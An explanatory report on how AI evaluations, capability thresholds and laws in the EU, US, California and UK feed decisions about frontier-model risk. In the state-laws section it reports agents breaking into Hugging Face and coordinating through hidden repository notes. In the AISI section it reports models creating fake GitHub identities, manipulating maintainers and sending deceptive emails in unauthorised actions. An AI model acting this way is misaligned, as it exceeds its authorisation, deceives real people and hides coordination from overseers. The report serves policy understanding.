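# How regulators, companies and the public use AI evaluations to judge the risk of new frontier models

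## From a test score to a decision about risk

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available. For example, GPT-6 Astra, which the American company OpenAI released in September 2026, can write software, do mathematics, browse the web and, with the right tools, break into computer systems. These abilities emerge in training rather than being programmed one by one, and developers do not know what a model can do until they test it, "and sometimes not even then" (Barnett and Thiergart, *Declare and Justify*, 2024). Companies and governments therefore base release decisions partly on test results, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

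An evaluation is any planned test of what a model can do, tends to do, or causes when people use it. Examples include measuring how far a model can break into a practice network and comparing how novices perform with and without a model's help. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of tasks and a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can compare models on it. In the benchmark ExploitBench, for example, a model receives a known software flaw and has to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. ExploitBench is also a dangerous-capability evaluation, which means it tests an ability that could enable severe harm, such as offensive hacking or help with biological weapons.

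Developers run such tests themselves and report the results at release in a system card, a document that also describes the model's safeguards. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) announced that the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Critical is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability that triggers a duty, a safeguard or a halt when a model reaches it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a goal.

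Government institutes test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly examined the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). The remaining group is outside evaluators, such as the security company Irregular, which published *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Outside evaluators are not always fully independent. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites research on early audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and sometimes could veto the publication of bad results.

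Many people who rely on evaluation results had no part in producing them. EU lawmakers gave benchmarks a role in the AI Act (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, 2025). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told organisations to reassess their cyber risk because two models had solved AISI's hardest hacking test.

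### Five steps, and what each one assumes

To get from a test to a decision about risk, someone chooses tasks, obtains a score, infers an ability from the score, infers a risk from the ability, and decides what to do. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write the general form of such reasoning as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that measurements M on a set of models F support a conclusion I only when combined with assumptions A. Borrowing from the testing theorist Michael Kane, they compare the inference to a bridge with several spans, which can collapse if one span fails, even if the others are sound.

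AISI's test "The Last Ones" goes through all five steps. It simulates an attack on a company network in 32 stages, from reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's older hacking puzzles test skills one at a time, whereas a real attacker has to chain dozens of actions across many machines. The choice of tasks assumes that the simulation includes whatever makes a real attack hard. The Last Ones includes the length and the chaining, but AISI acknowledges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it has no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. Barnett and Thiergart add a stricter condition for concluding from a model's failure that it can't do the dangerous task. Success at the substitute task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one, because otherwise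 a model that fails the test may still cause the harm by another route.

In results that AISI reported in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 stages in three of ten attempts and completed 22 on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. These numbers are informative only if the model had not seen the solutions in training and the attempts are numerous enough to show what it usually does. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% at the 95% confidence level. It is important that the model finished at all, but the 30% figure deserves little weight. Scoring can also fail outright if models have trained on the questions. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), an audit of an index of AI capability, found that benchmarks worked differently for models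 released after the benchmarks were published, which is a sign of such training.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) adopts a definition in which a system has the capability to do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A score records only how the model performed in the test, so inferring a capability from it assumes adequate elicitation, meaning enough effort in the test (prompts, tools, computing time, extra training) to bring out the model's full capability. AISI allowed each attempt 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still rising at that limit.

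Whether a tight token limit is a flaw depends on what the score is used to claim. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) illustrates this with a hacking test like this one. The score correctly measures what the model can do on that budget, but it misstates the model's general ability to attack and may not carry over to an attacker who spends more.

AISI therefore stated its finding as a minimum, saying that Mythos Preview is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone has given it access. A success supports a minimum even when elicitation is poor, but a failure supports a maximum only when elicitation is nearly complete. Mythos Preview also failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems. AISI warned against concluding that the model is bad at attacking such systems, because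 it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the simulation. By contrast, most researchers report benchmark results as if they were the capability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026).

The step from ability to risk needs the most outside information. Safety engineers express risk as the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood. Capability tests measure neither, and Ziosi and colleagues conclude that "they alone cannot express risk". Institutions still use capability as a proxy for risk because they can test a model before release, when they cannot yet observe the harm. The proxy works if the other causes of harm stay roughly constant: who has the model, what it costs to run, how those users first get into a network, and how many networks are vulnerable.

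Events in 2026 show how loosely capability scores and actual attacks can be connected. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier AI could transform hacking within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in late September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September. It attributed the attacks' greater speed and scale and lower costs largely to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. Price and availability, which capability scores don't measure, played a large part in these changes.

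The same NCSC statement illustrates marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond a stated baseline, such as existing models and the internet. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports the agency as saying that none of the weaknesses under attack were new and that the tools gave typical attackers "no new capability". The added risk looks small if the baseline is what attackers already knew how to do, but not if it is how many attacks they previously had the resources to carry out, so a claim about marginal risk means little unless it names the baseline.

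The last step is the decision, which assumes that the response suits the harm a mistake would do. After the Mythos Preview result, AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access and keep logs. That advice takes little effort to follow and helps even if AISI overestimated the model, so an uncertain inference is enough to justify it. Decisions about release need better evidence, because restricting a model too much or too little does harm. OpenAI delayed Astra in August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported, and in September it limited access to the model's strongest hacking functions. It acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by defenders, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

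### Three questions that institutions ask of a score

People often use the same test score to answer three different questions. A business customer choosing between products wants to know how models rank. A regulator or a company safety team wants to know whether a model falls below a set level of danger, such as OpenAI's Critical threshold. Anyone who has already accepted last year's model wants to know whether the new one is more capable.

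A test can rank models correctly without showing whether any of them is below the level considered dangerous. Suppose a test misstates every model's true level *a* by the same amount *b*, so that the score is *s* = *a* + *b*. The model with the higher *a* still gets the higher score, whatever *b* is. But we can't tell from the score whether *a* is below the dangerous level *L* unless we know *b*, because *a* = *s* − *b*.

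In real tests, too, the order of models can stay stable while their scores change. In *The Price of Intelligence*, dropping six suspect benchmarks out of ten left the order of 496 models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, with new pictures, models did about 11% to 14% worse but stayed in the same order. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on scientific requests, three AI models judged the work of nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the judges. The judges agreed almost perfectly on the order (0.955 on a scale where 1 is full agreement), but two judges each gave two models a grade of 8 or higher, while the third gave none a grade that high. A rule that required safeguards from grade 8 upwards would have applied to two models or none, depending on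 the judge.

The Last Ones had no defenders, which made the attack easier for every model. The test can therefore rank Mythos Preview above Opus 4.6, but it can't show whether either could take over a well-defended company. Even the ranking might have been different with defenders watching, since a stealthier model might have overtaken the others.

People comparing a model with its predecessor usually want to know how much it has improved, and the answer depends heavily on the test. Three testers compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model for hacking. OpenAI used ExploitBench and a second exploit-building test, ExploitGym, with its production safeguards off. Irregular ran its own single-skill tasks. AISI used Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, and reported the outcome in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra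 solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% | OpenAI |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% | Irregular |
| Evading detection | 51% | 52% | Irregular |
| Zero Energy | solved in no attempt | solved in every completed run | AISI |

The two models look equal on the evasion figures alone, but a generation apart on Zero Energy alone. The true gap on ExploitBench may be wider than 21.5 points, because Astra had no room to score higher.

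All three testers found that Astra did at least as well as its predecessor on everything in the table. It was less clear whether the model had crossed the threshold for dangerous capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concludes that it meets the Critical threshold. Irregular judged that its offensive use could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems", but saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be true, because "hardened" and "fully hardened" are different standards, and neither is a benchmark score.

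### How results go out of date

A result is out of date when it no longer informs a decision, even if it was accurate at the time. Results go out of date in three ways, each of which weakens a different step in the reasoning from task to decision.

The test may be too easy to tell the strongest models apart. OpenAI writes that Astra "saturates" ExploitBench, so the benchmark cannot measure how much stronger a successor is. Only harder tasks will fix this. In the Mythos Preview report, AISI expected its own simulations without defences to stop distinguishing the strongest models. It then built a series of harder simulations, and by December two models had solved the hardest of them.

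The model may also have changed while keeping its name. A newer version of Claude Mythos completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three of ten for the version AISI had tested before, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, that difference could be luck. Cooling Tower is better evidence of improvement, because the newer version solved it in three of ten attempts and no earlier model had solved it at all. The old score no longer reflected the ability of the model now in use, but the tasks were still good, so repeating the test was enough to update it.

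Finally, the conditions of use may have changed even if the model has not. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix to Astra's system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. Such an agent has more chances to do damage than a chatbot that waits for a question, even if both would get the same score on every benchmark. Attackers change the conditions as well. The hacking software in the NCSC's November warning began as a tool for authorised security testing, and attackers now pair it with cheap open models. If a tester scored such a model on its own before the software spread, the score may still be correct, but the risk needs to be assessed again.

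## What laws and government testing programmes do with results

OpenAI was applying its own standard when it announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level of hacking ability. The legal obligations that follow from such a result depend on the jurisdiction. The EU requires developers to test their most capable models, decide whether the risk is acceptable and justify that decision to a regulator that can fine them. California requires them to publish a summary of their risk assessments and to keep the promises in their own safety policies. The US federal government has a classified hacking test, but gets access to a model before release only if the developer agrees. The UK government also tests models by agreement, and its testers have no power to stop a release.

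| | Who runs the tests | What triggers a duty | Who sees the results | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The developer, normally with outside evaluators | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or a decision by the European Commission | The EU's AI Office; the public gets at most a summary | Demand information, test the model, restrict its sale, impose fines |
| US federal order | The National Security Agency and other agencies | Nothing; a high score leads to a request for early access | The government, and the developer "as appropriate" | Nothing further under the order if the developer declines |
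| California | The developer | More than 10²⁶ training operations, with extra duties for large companies | The public, in summary | Seek penalties if the developer breaks its publication duties or its own policy |
| UK | The AI Security Institute | Nothing | The institute, and the public when it publishes | Give advice |

### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those "with systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The article provides for judging this with technical tools, "including indicators and benchmarks". It also presumes, without requiring a test, that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as one multiplication).

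The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* lists the criteria it must consider, including the size of the model and of its training data, the computing power used, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, and how many businesses and people use the model. In guidance on AI agents, the Commission adds that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A fairly small model that becomes highly capable when given a browser and a code editor can therefore come under the same duties as a very large one, but only after officials notice it.

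The developer of a model in this class must evaluate it, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, reduce the systemic risks it finds, and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify a benchmark or a passing score. Developers can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice, a more detailed, voluntary rulebook that independent experts drafted for the Commission, published in July 2025, or by other means.

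The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, separates the evaluation from the decision. Measure 3.2, which covers the evaluation, requires signatories to run "at least state-of-the-art" tests for each systemic risk. All signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale hacking; and harmful manipulation of people. They may choose among question sets, benchmarks, simulations, uplift studies (experiments comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help) and other methods. They must also include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, because a benchmark can only reveal abilities that its designers thought to test.

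Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of how probable and how severe the harm is. A developer may give a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or call the risk "moderate". Two companies could use that word for very different probabilities, so the regulator can't compare their estimates without reading the reasoning behind them.

Under Measure 4.1, the developer compares its findings with risk tiers it has written itself. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Developers may therefore have to add tiers as models improve. For example, Critical is the highest level on OpenAI's scale for hacking, so a signatory that used only that scale would have to add a higher tier before assessing Astra under the Code.

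The developer must also leave a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests, improvements to the model after the assessment, and safeguards that users might get around. For example, if a tier begins at a score of 60% and the developer thinks better prompts and tools could add up to 15 points, it should treat 45% as the limit. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size, so two careful developers could reach opposite decisions from the same score.

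Measure 4.2 allows a developer to proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must take the necessary steps, such as withholding the model, recalling it or restricting access, then add safeguards and repeat the analysis. A developer may still proceed with a model that reaches a high tier if strong safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable. No public official sets the tiers, runs the tests or approves the release in this process.

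The developer must give a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days later, provided the developer sends an interim version without delay. The report must contain every evaluation result that matters for understanding the risks, an account of how the testers elicited the model's abilities, and at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also explain why the developer went ahead with the release, and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The developer needs to publish a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

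The Code also requires a developer to update its report if the model gains new tools or more computing power, if people start using it in materially different ways, or if new findings undermine the tests. Always-on agents such as OpenAI's "dots" are one such change. The developer must also send a new report on its most capable models at least every six months. Exceptions include models it can show to be similarly safe to an earlier accepted model.

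The AI Office could not enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). These powers apply wherever a company is headquartered, and refusing a request for information is enough for a fine.

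The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the Office, discusses them in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. He had found the Office very cooperative until then, and he thought the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. He thinks the Office now expects developers to have checked whether their models carry systemic risk and to have drafted the necessary documents. Developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing. It will need that expertise because a regulator that only reads a developer's report can find gaps in the reasoning but can't easily tell whether a low score reflects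 a weak model or a weak test.

### The US federal government

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that relies on a government test instead of the developer's. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model has reached it. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order could have given this role to a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead of an intelligence agency.

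A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on meets the definition. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the two sides choose together. These might be companies that run critical infrastructure, which would use the early access to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The order also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain covered models where appropriate. A high score is therefore a reason both to inspect a model and to get it to defenders quickly, whereas a high tier in the EU's Code is only a reason for caution.

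The order expressly rules out compulsory licences or approvals for new models, so it does not let the government delay a release if a developer declines to take part. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that the scheme is still not fully voluntary, because developers cannot opt out of the NSA's assessments and may not learn the outcome. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute think tank, made the same point about the designation: "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." The objection is strongest for models already on sale, because the NSA can obtain those like anyone else but can hardly run its benchmark on an unreleased model without the developer's help.

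White House staff showed companies the resulting framework on 4 August but did not publish it. According to people briefed on the meetings, cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers models that are closed-source (outsiders can use them but not download them), have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, without defining the last two terms. In September companies were still unsure how to apply the definition. One source in the same article said the government was in effect relying on developers to know when they were making a new frontier model.

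During the review, models stay in high-security storage, with detailed logs of who uses them. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to release as possible. This makes the results more useful, because tests of an early version may understate what the released model can do. But it also means that a company may have used the model internally for months before any official examines it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, notes that earlier proposals for regulation often missed this internal use. The framework would limit employees' access to the model during the 30-day review, though apparently not before.

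Open models, whose files anyone can download, fall outside the scheme, and so do models from developers who see no benefit in Washington's goodwill. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for the Chinese models Kimi K3 and Qwen. Anyone can still test an open model after its release, as CAISI and AISI did with Kimi K3, but by then governments have lost the 30 days' warning that early access would give them, and they can't recall the files.

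Coverage of American developers also depends on which companies take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that gaps could arise if companies decline, if officials define covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were participating, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026).

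The benchmark is also narrow in subject. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* notes that the order does not address AI governance outside cybersecurity. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not reach the threshold. Much of the public criticism concerns other matters. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* criticises the benchmark's secrecy, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's role as both author and judge of the standard.

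This order gives the government no power to make a developer suspend access to a model, but the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to do so for a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. A developer deciding whether to cooperate will have this in mind.

Civilian testing continues alongside the NSA's work. Under earlier agreements, NIST received major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but the agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for publishing the results. In July 2026 NIST also announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data keeps models from training on the answers, as long as developers never see it.

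Congress has not yet made any of this compulsory. The Congressional Research Service cites one bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, and a discussion draft that covers transparency, assessment and security testing. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal, would place oversight of frontier AI under a civilian-led federal framework. Nolan quotes its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, who argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

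### California, New York and Illinois

Without a federal law, the binding American rules on frontier testing come from the states. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework explaining how they set capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and assess whether a model has reached them. When they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including the results and how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

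SB 53 doesn't prescribe any test or passing score, but results have legal force because companies must comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company's framework says a certain result will lead to extra safeguards, and the company gets that result but does nothing, it has broken the law as well as its own policy. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. One drawback is that a company with a vague framework has fewer commitments it can be penalised for breaking.

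According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), legislators who make rules too early may lock in bad methods, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. California's SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence legislators lack. Under its "trust but verify" approach, the law trusts companies, which have most of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and it gives public bodies the power to check what they disclose. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, describes all three states' laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends compulsory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

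Some benchmarks, such as ExploitBench, are already too easy for the best model, which is a good reason not to write a particular benchmark into a statute. But a published summary does little to help outsiders verify a result, because they can see that a model stayed below a threshold without learning how hard the testers tried to bring out its abilities. The EU's AI Office at least receives random samples from each relevant test and can ask for more. Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

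The need for better incident reporting became clear in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's researchers traced the episode to May, when agents struggling with assigned security tasks began leaving each other notes in an internal software repository. Over time the agents used the notes to share partial exploits and divide up the work. The state laws do not cover the break-in, according to Axios, and the industry has no formal reporting process of its own. The EU's Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved.

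### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK has no comparable law for frontier models. Some developers voluntarily let AISI test their models before release, and it can test others once they are available. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety chapter praised the institute's technical staff and said it "does not even have regulation to enforce". Its results matter because others act on them, as the National Cyber Security Centre did with its warning in December.

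One result from July 2026 concerned models' behaviour rather than their hacking ability. During cybersecurity evaluations, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models invented identities on the software platform GitHub, tried to manipulate the maintainers of real software projects, and sent deceptive emails. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards, so the result doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour. AISI also said that the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. They are therefore not independent observations, and the difference in counts isn't good evidence that Mythos 5 is more dangerous than Sol.

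The finding still matters for what governments should test. The models went after targets that nobody had assigned to them, and AISI's researchers do not fully understand why. A benchmark of hacking ability would measure how skilfully a model does this, but not how likely it is to do it unprompted. The EU's Code requires signatories to evaluate both a model's capabilities and its propensities, meaning its tendencies to behave in certain ways. The American order mentions only "advanced cyber capabilities". In the UK, the immediate consequence was that AISI began building new network controls and real-time monitoring for its own evaluations.

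### Computing-power thresholds and capability tests

Before these regimes can use a result, they have to decide which models need attention. The EU and California start mainly from the computing power used in training, while the American order starts from a capability test. *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act offers a fair standard for comparing the two approaches, which is that thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and the associated systemic risk.

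The case for using computing power is mainly practical, because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives about 15 trillion tokens as typical of leading models at the time. With that much text, a model with roughly 110 billion parameters takes 10²⁵ operations to train.

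Computing power is also difficult to hide or manipulate. Large training runs need scarce chips and a lot of electricity, both of which a regulator can track. Test scores are easier to influence, since a developer that wants a low score can put less effort into elicitation. Caputo adds that a high threshold keeps the burden on large companies, which are best able to bear it, and away from ordinary users.

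Computing power is becoming a worse predictor of a model's ability. In January 2025, Caputo cited reports that companies were getting smaller gains from ever larger pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, though he acknowledged that experts disagreed about this. He also observed that "reasoning" models improve by computing for longer while they work on a question, and that a threshold for training doesn't count this computation. That second observation has held up better. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was still improving when it reached AISI's token limit, so its ability depends partly on how much its user is willing to spend, even though the amount of computation used to train it stays the same.

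Article 51's threshold refers to the cumulative computation used for training, and Caputo doubts that this wording covers the newer methods unless one stretches it quite far. SB 53's threshold, by contrast, expressly includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. Neither threshold includes the computing power used to run the finished model.

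A fixed threshold can also catch too many models. When the Code came out in July 2025, the chairs of its safety chapter warned that the threshold of 10²⁵ operations might soon stop identifying only the most advanced models, because estimates suggested that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They had written the chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. If it applied to many more, the AI Office would have to spread its limited staff across models that pose no special danger, and the developers of those models would have to do assessments meant for frontier models. The chairs asked the Commission to raise the threshold, give developers a quick way to contest the presumption, and explore criteria based on capabilities.

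*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the EU's Joint Research Centre, proposes one such criterion. It would apply principal components analysis to many models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks. This statistical method finds the few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. In the simplest case, each model gets a single number, *c* = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …, where each *s* is its score on a benchmark and each *w* is that benchmark's weight. Models with a sufficiently high *c* would count as having high-impact capabilities, regardless of how much computing power their training used.

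A general index comes closer to what the Act is supposed to measure, and a fluke on one benchmark would have little effect on the overall score. But someone would have to keep replacing the benchmarks that leading models saturate and recalculating the weights. The index could also miss a model that is average at most things but exceptionally good at hacking, so a regulator would need a separate test of that ability.

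Relying on tests alone also makes it hard to decide which models to test. Caputo asked whether every general-purpose model would have to be evaluated to find out whether the strict rules apply to it, and how the AI Office would find the resources. He expected the computing threshold to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, because it at least gives a definite answer. The American framework gave no such answer, and months after the order, developers still had to guess whether their models were covered.

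Computing power therefore works best as a first filter to identify which developers must test their models, while the tests determine which safeguards are necessary. The EU's system already works this way. A developer can contest the presumption if the filter catches a harmless model, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model on other grounds if the filter misses it. Both options depend on capability tests that still distinguish between current models, so raising the threshold would reduce the number of tests but not the need to keep them up to date.

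To help make up for late test results, the Code also requires developers to estimate when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and to state their assumptions and uncertainties. These forecasts give the regulator some of the early warning that computing power provides, but they are about what models will be able to do. They come from the developers themselves and may be wrong.

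## How developers use tests to rule out dangerous capabilities

The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 let developers write their own capability thresholds and choose their own tests. Anthropic does this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. These frameworks also commit the companies to safeguards at each threshold. All three have justified releases partly by arguing that the new model failed tests that a dangerous model would pass. By 2026 the best models were passing many of those tests, so the companies needed other grounds for their release decisions.

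### The argument from failure

To rule out a dangerous capability, a developer sets a capability threshold, chooses tasks that any model above it should be able to do, and treats failure on those tasks as evidence that the model is below it. In February 2026, for example, one of Anthropic's thresholds was AI R&D-4, which a model reaches when it can "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. No benchmark can cover a researcher's whole job, so Anthropic used shorter tasks. One task is to make a piece of low-level code run 100 times faster, which Anthropic estimates would take an expert one to eight hours. A model that can't do this probably couldn't replace the researcher.

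The other two frameworks use the same reasoning but different terms. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework sets "indicative thresholds" on automated tests, and a model that reaches one gets a closer examination. Google DeepMind defines "critical capability levels" and runs early-warning tests that should raise an alert before a model reaches one.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests, which are harder and can show that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic uses one set of virology tasks for both purposes. A score below 50% rules out the lower of its two biology thresholds, a score above 80% is evidence that the model has reached it, and a score in between calls for more testing. Even after a rule-in result, the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the model has crossed the threshold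 based on all the evidence.

Passing a rule-out test therefore says much less than failing it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is above a threshold. The test is easy: a model above the threshold passes 98% of the time, and a model below it passes 60% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is above the threshold after each result:

P(above | fail) = (0.2 × 0.02) / (0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.4) ≈ 1%

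P(above | pass) = (0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 29%

Failing the test cuts the chance that a model has the dangerous capability from 20% to 1%, while passing raises it only to 29%. The developer therefore learns little from a pass and can no longer use that test for reassurance.

The 1% figure depends on good elicitation. If poor prompts or missing tools made a dangerous model fail 30% of the time instead of 2%, a failure would still leave a 16% chance that the model was dangerous. Anthropic tries to prevent this by giving models suitable tools, rewriting prompts after studying failures, and testing "helpful-only" versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. For its automated biology tests, it reports the highest score any version achieved.

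### Claude Opus 4.6

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not reached its AI research threshold, AI R&D-4, or its weapons threshold, CBRN-4. A model reaches CBRN-4 if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Reaching either threshold would have triggered further duties under the company's policy. However, Anthropic acknowledged that the model had "roughly reached" the scores it had set in advance as the limit for easily ruling out AI R&D-4. Several of the results below are best attempts rather than averages.

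| Task | Score needed to pass | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code | 100 times faster | 190 times; 427 times with experimental tools |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 4 times faster | 34 times |
| Making a weaker model better at a text-based task | 0.9 | 0.975 |
| Training a controller for a four-legged robot | 12 | 21.99 |
| Forecasting a time series, hard version (lower is better) | error of 5.3 | error of 5.86 |
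| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language, complex tests | 90% | 65.8% |
| Small research projects based on Anthropic's own work | 0.6 | 0.612 |

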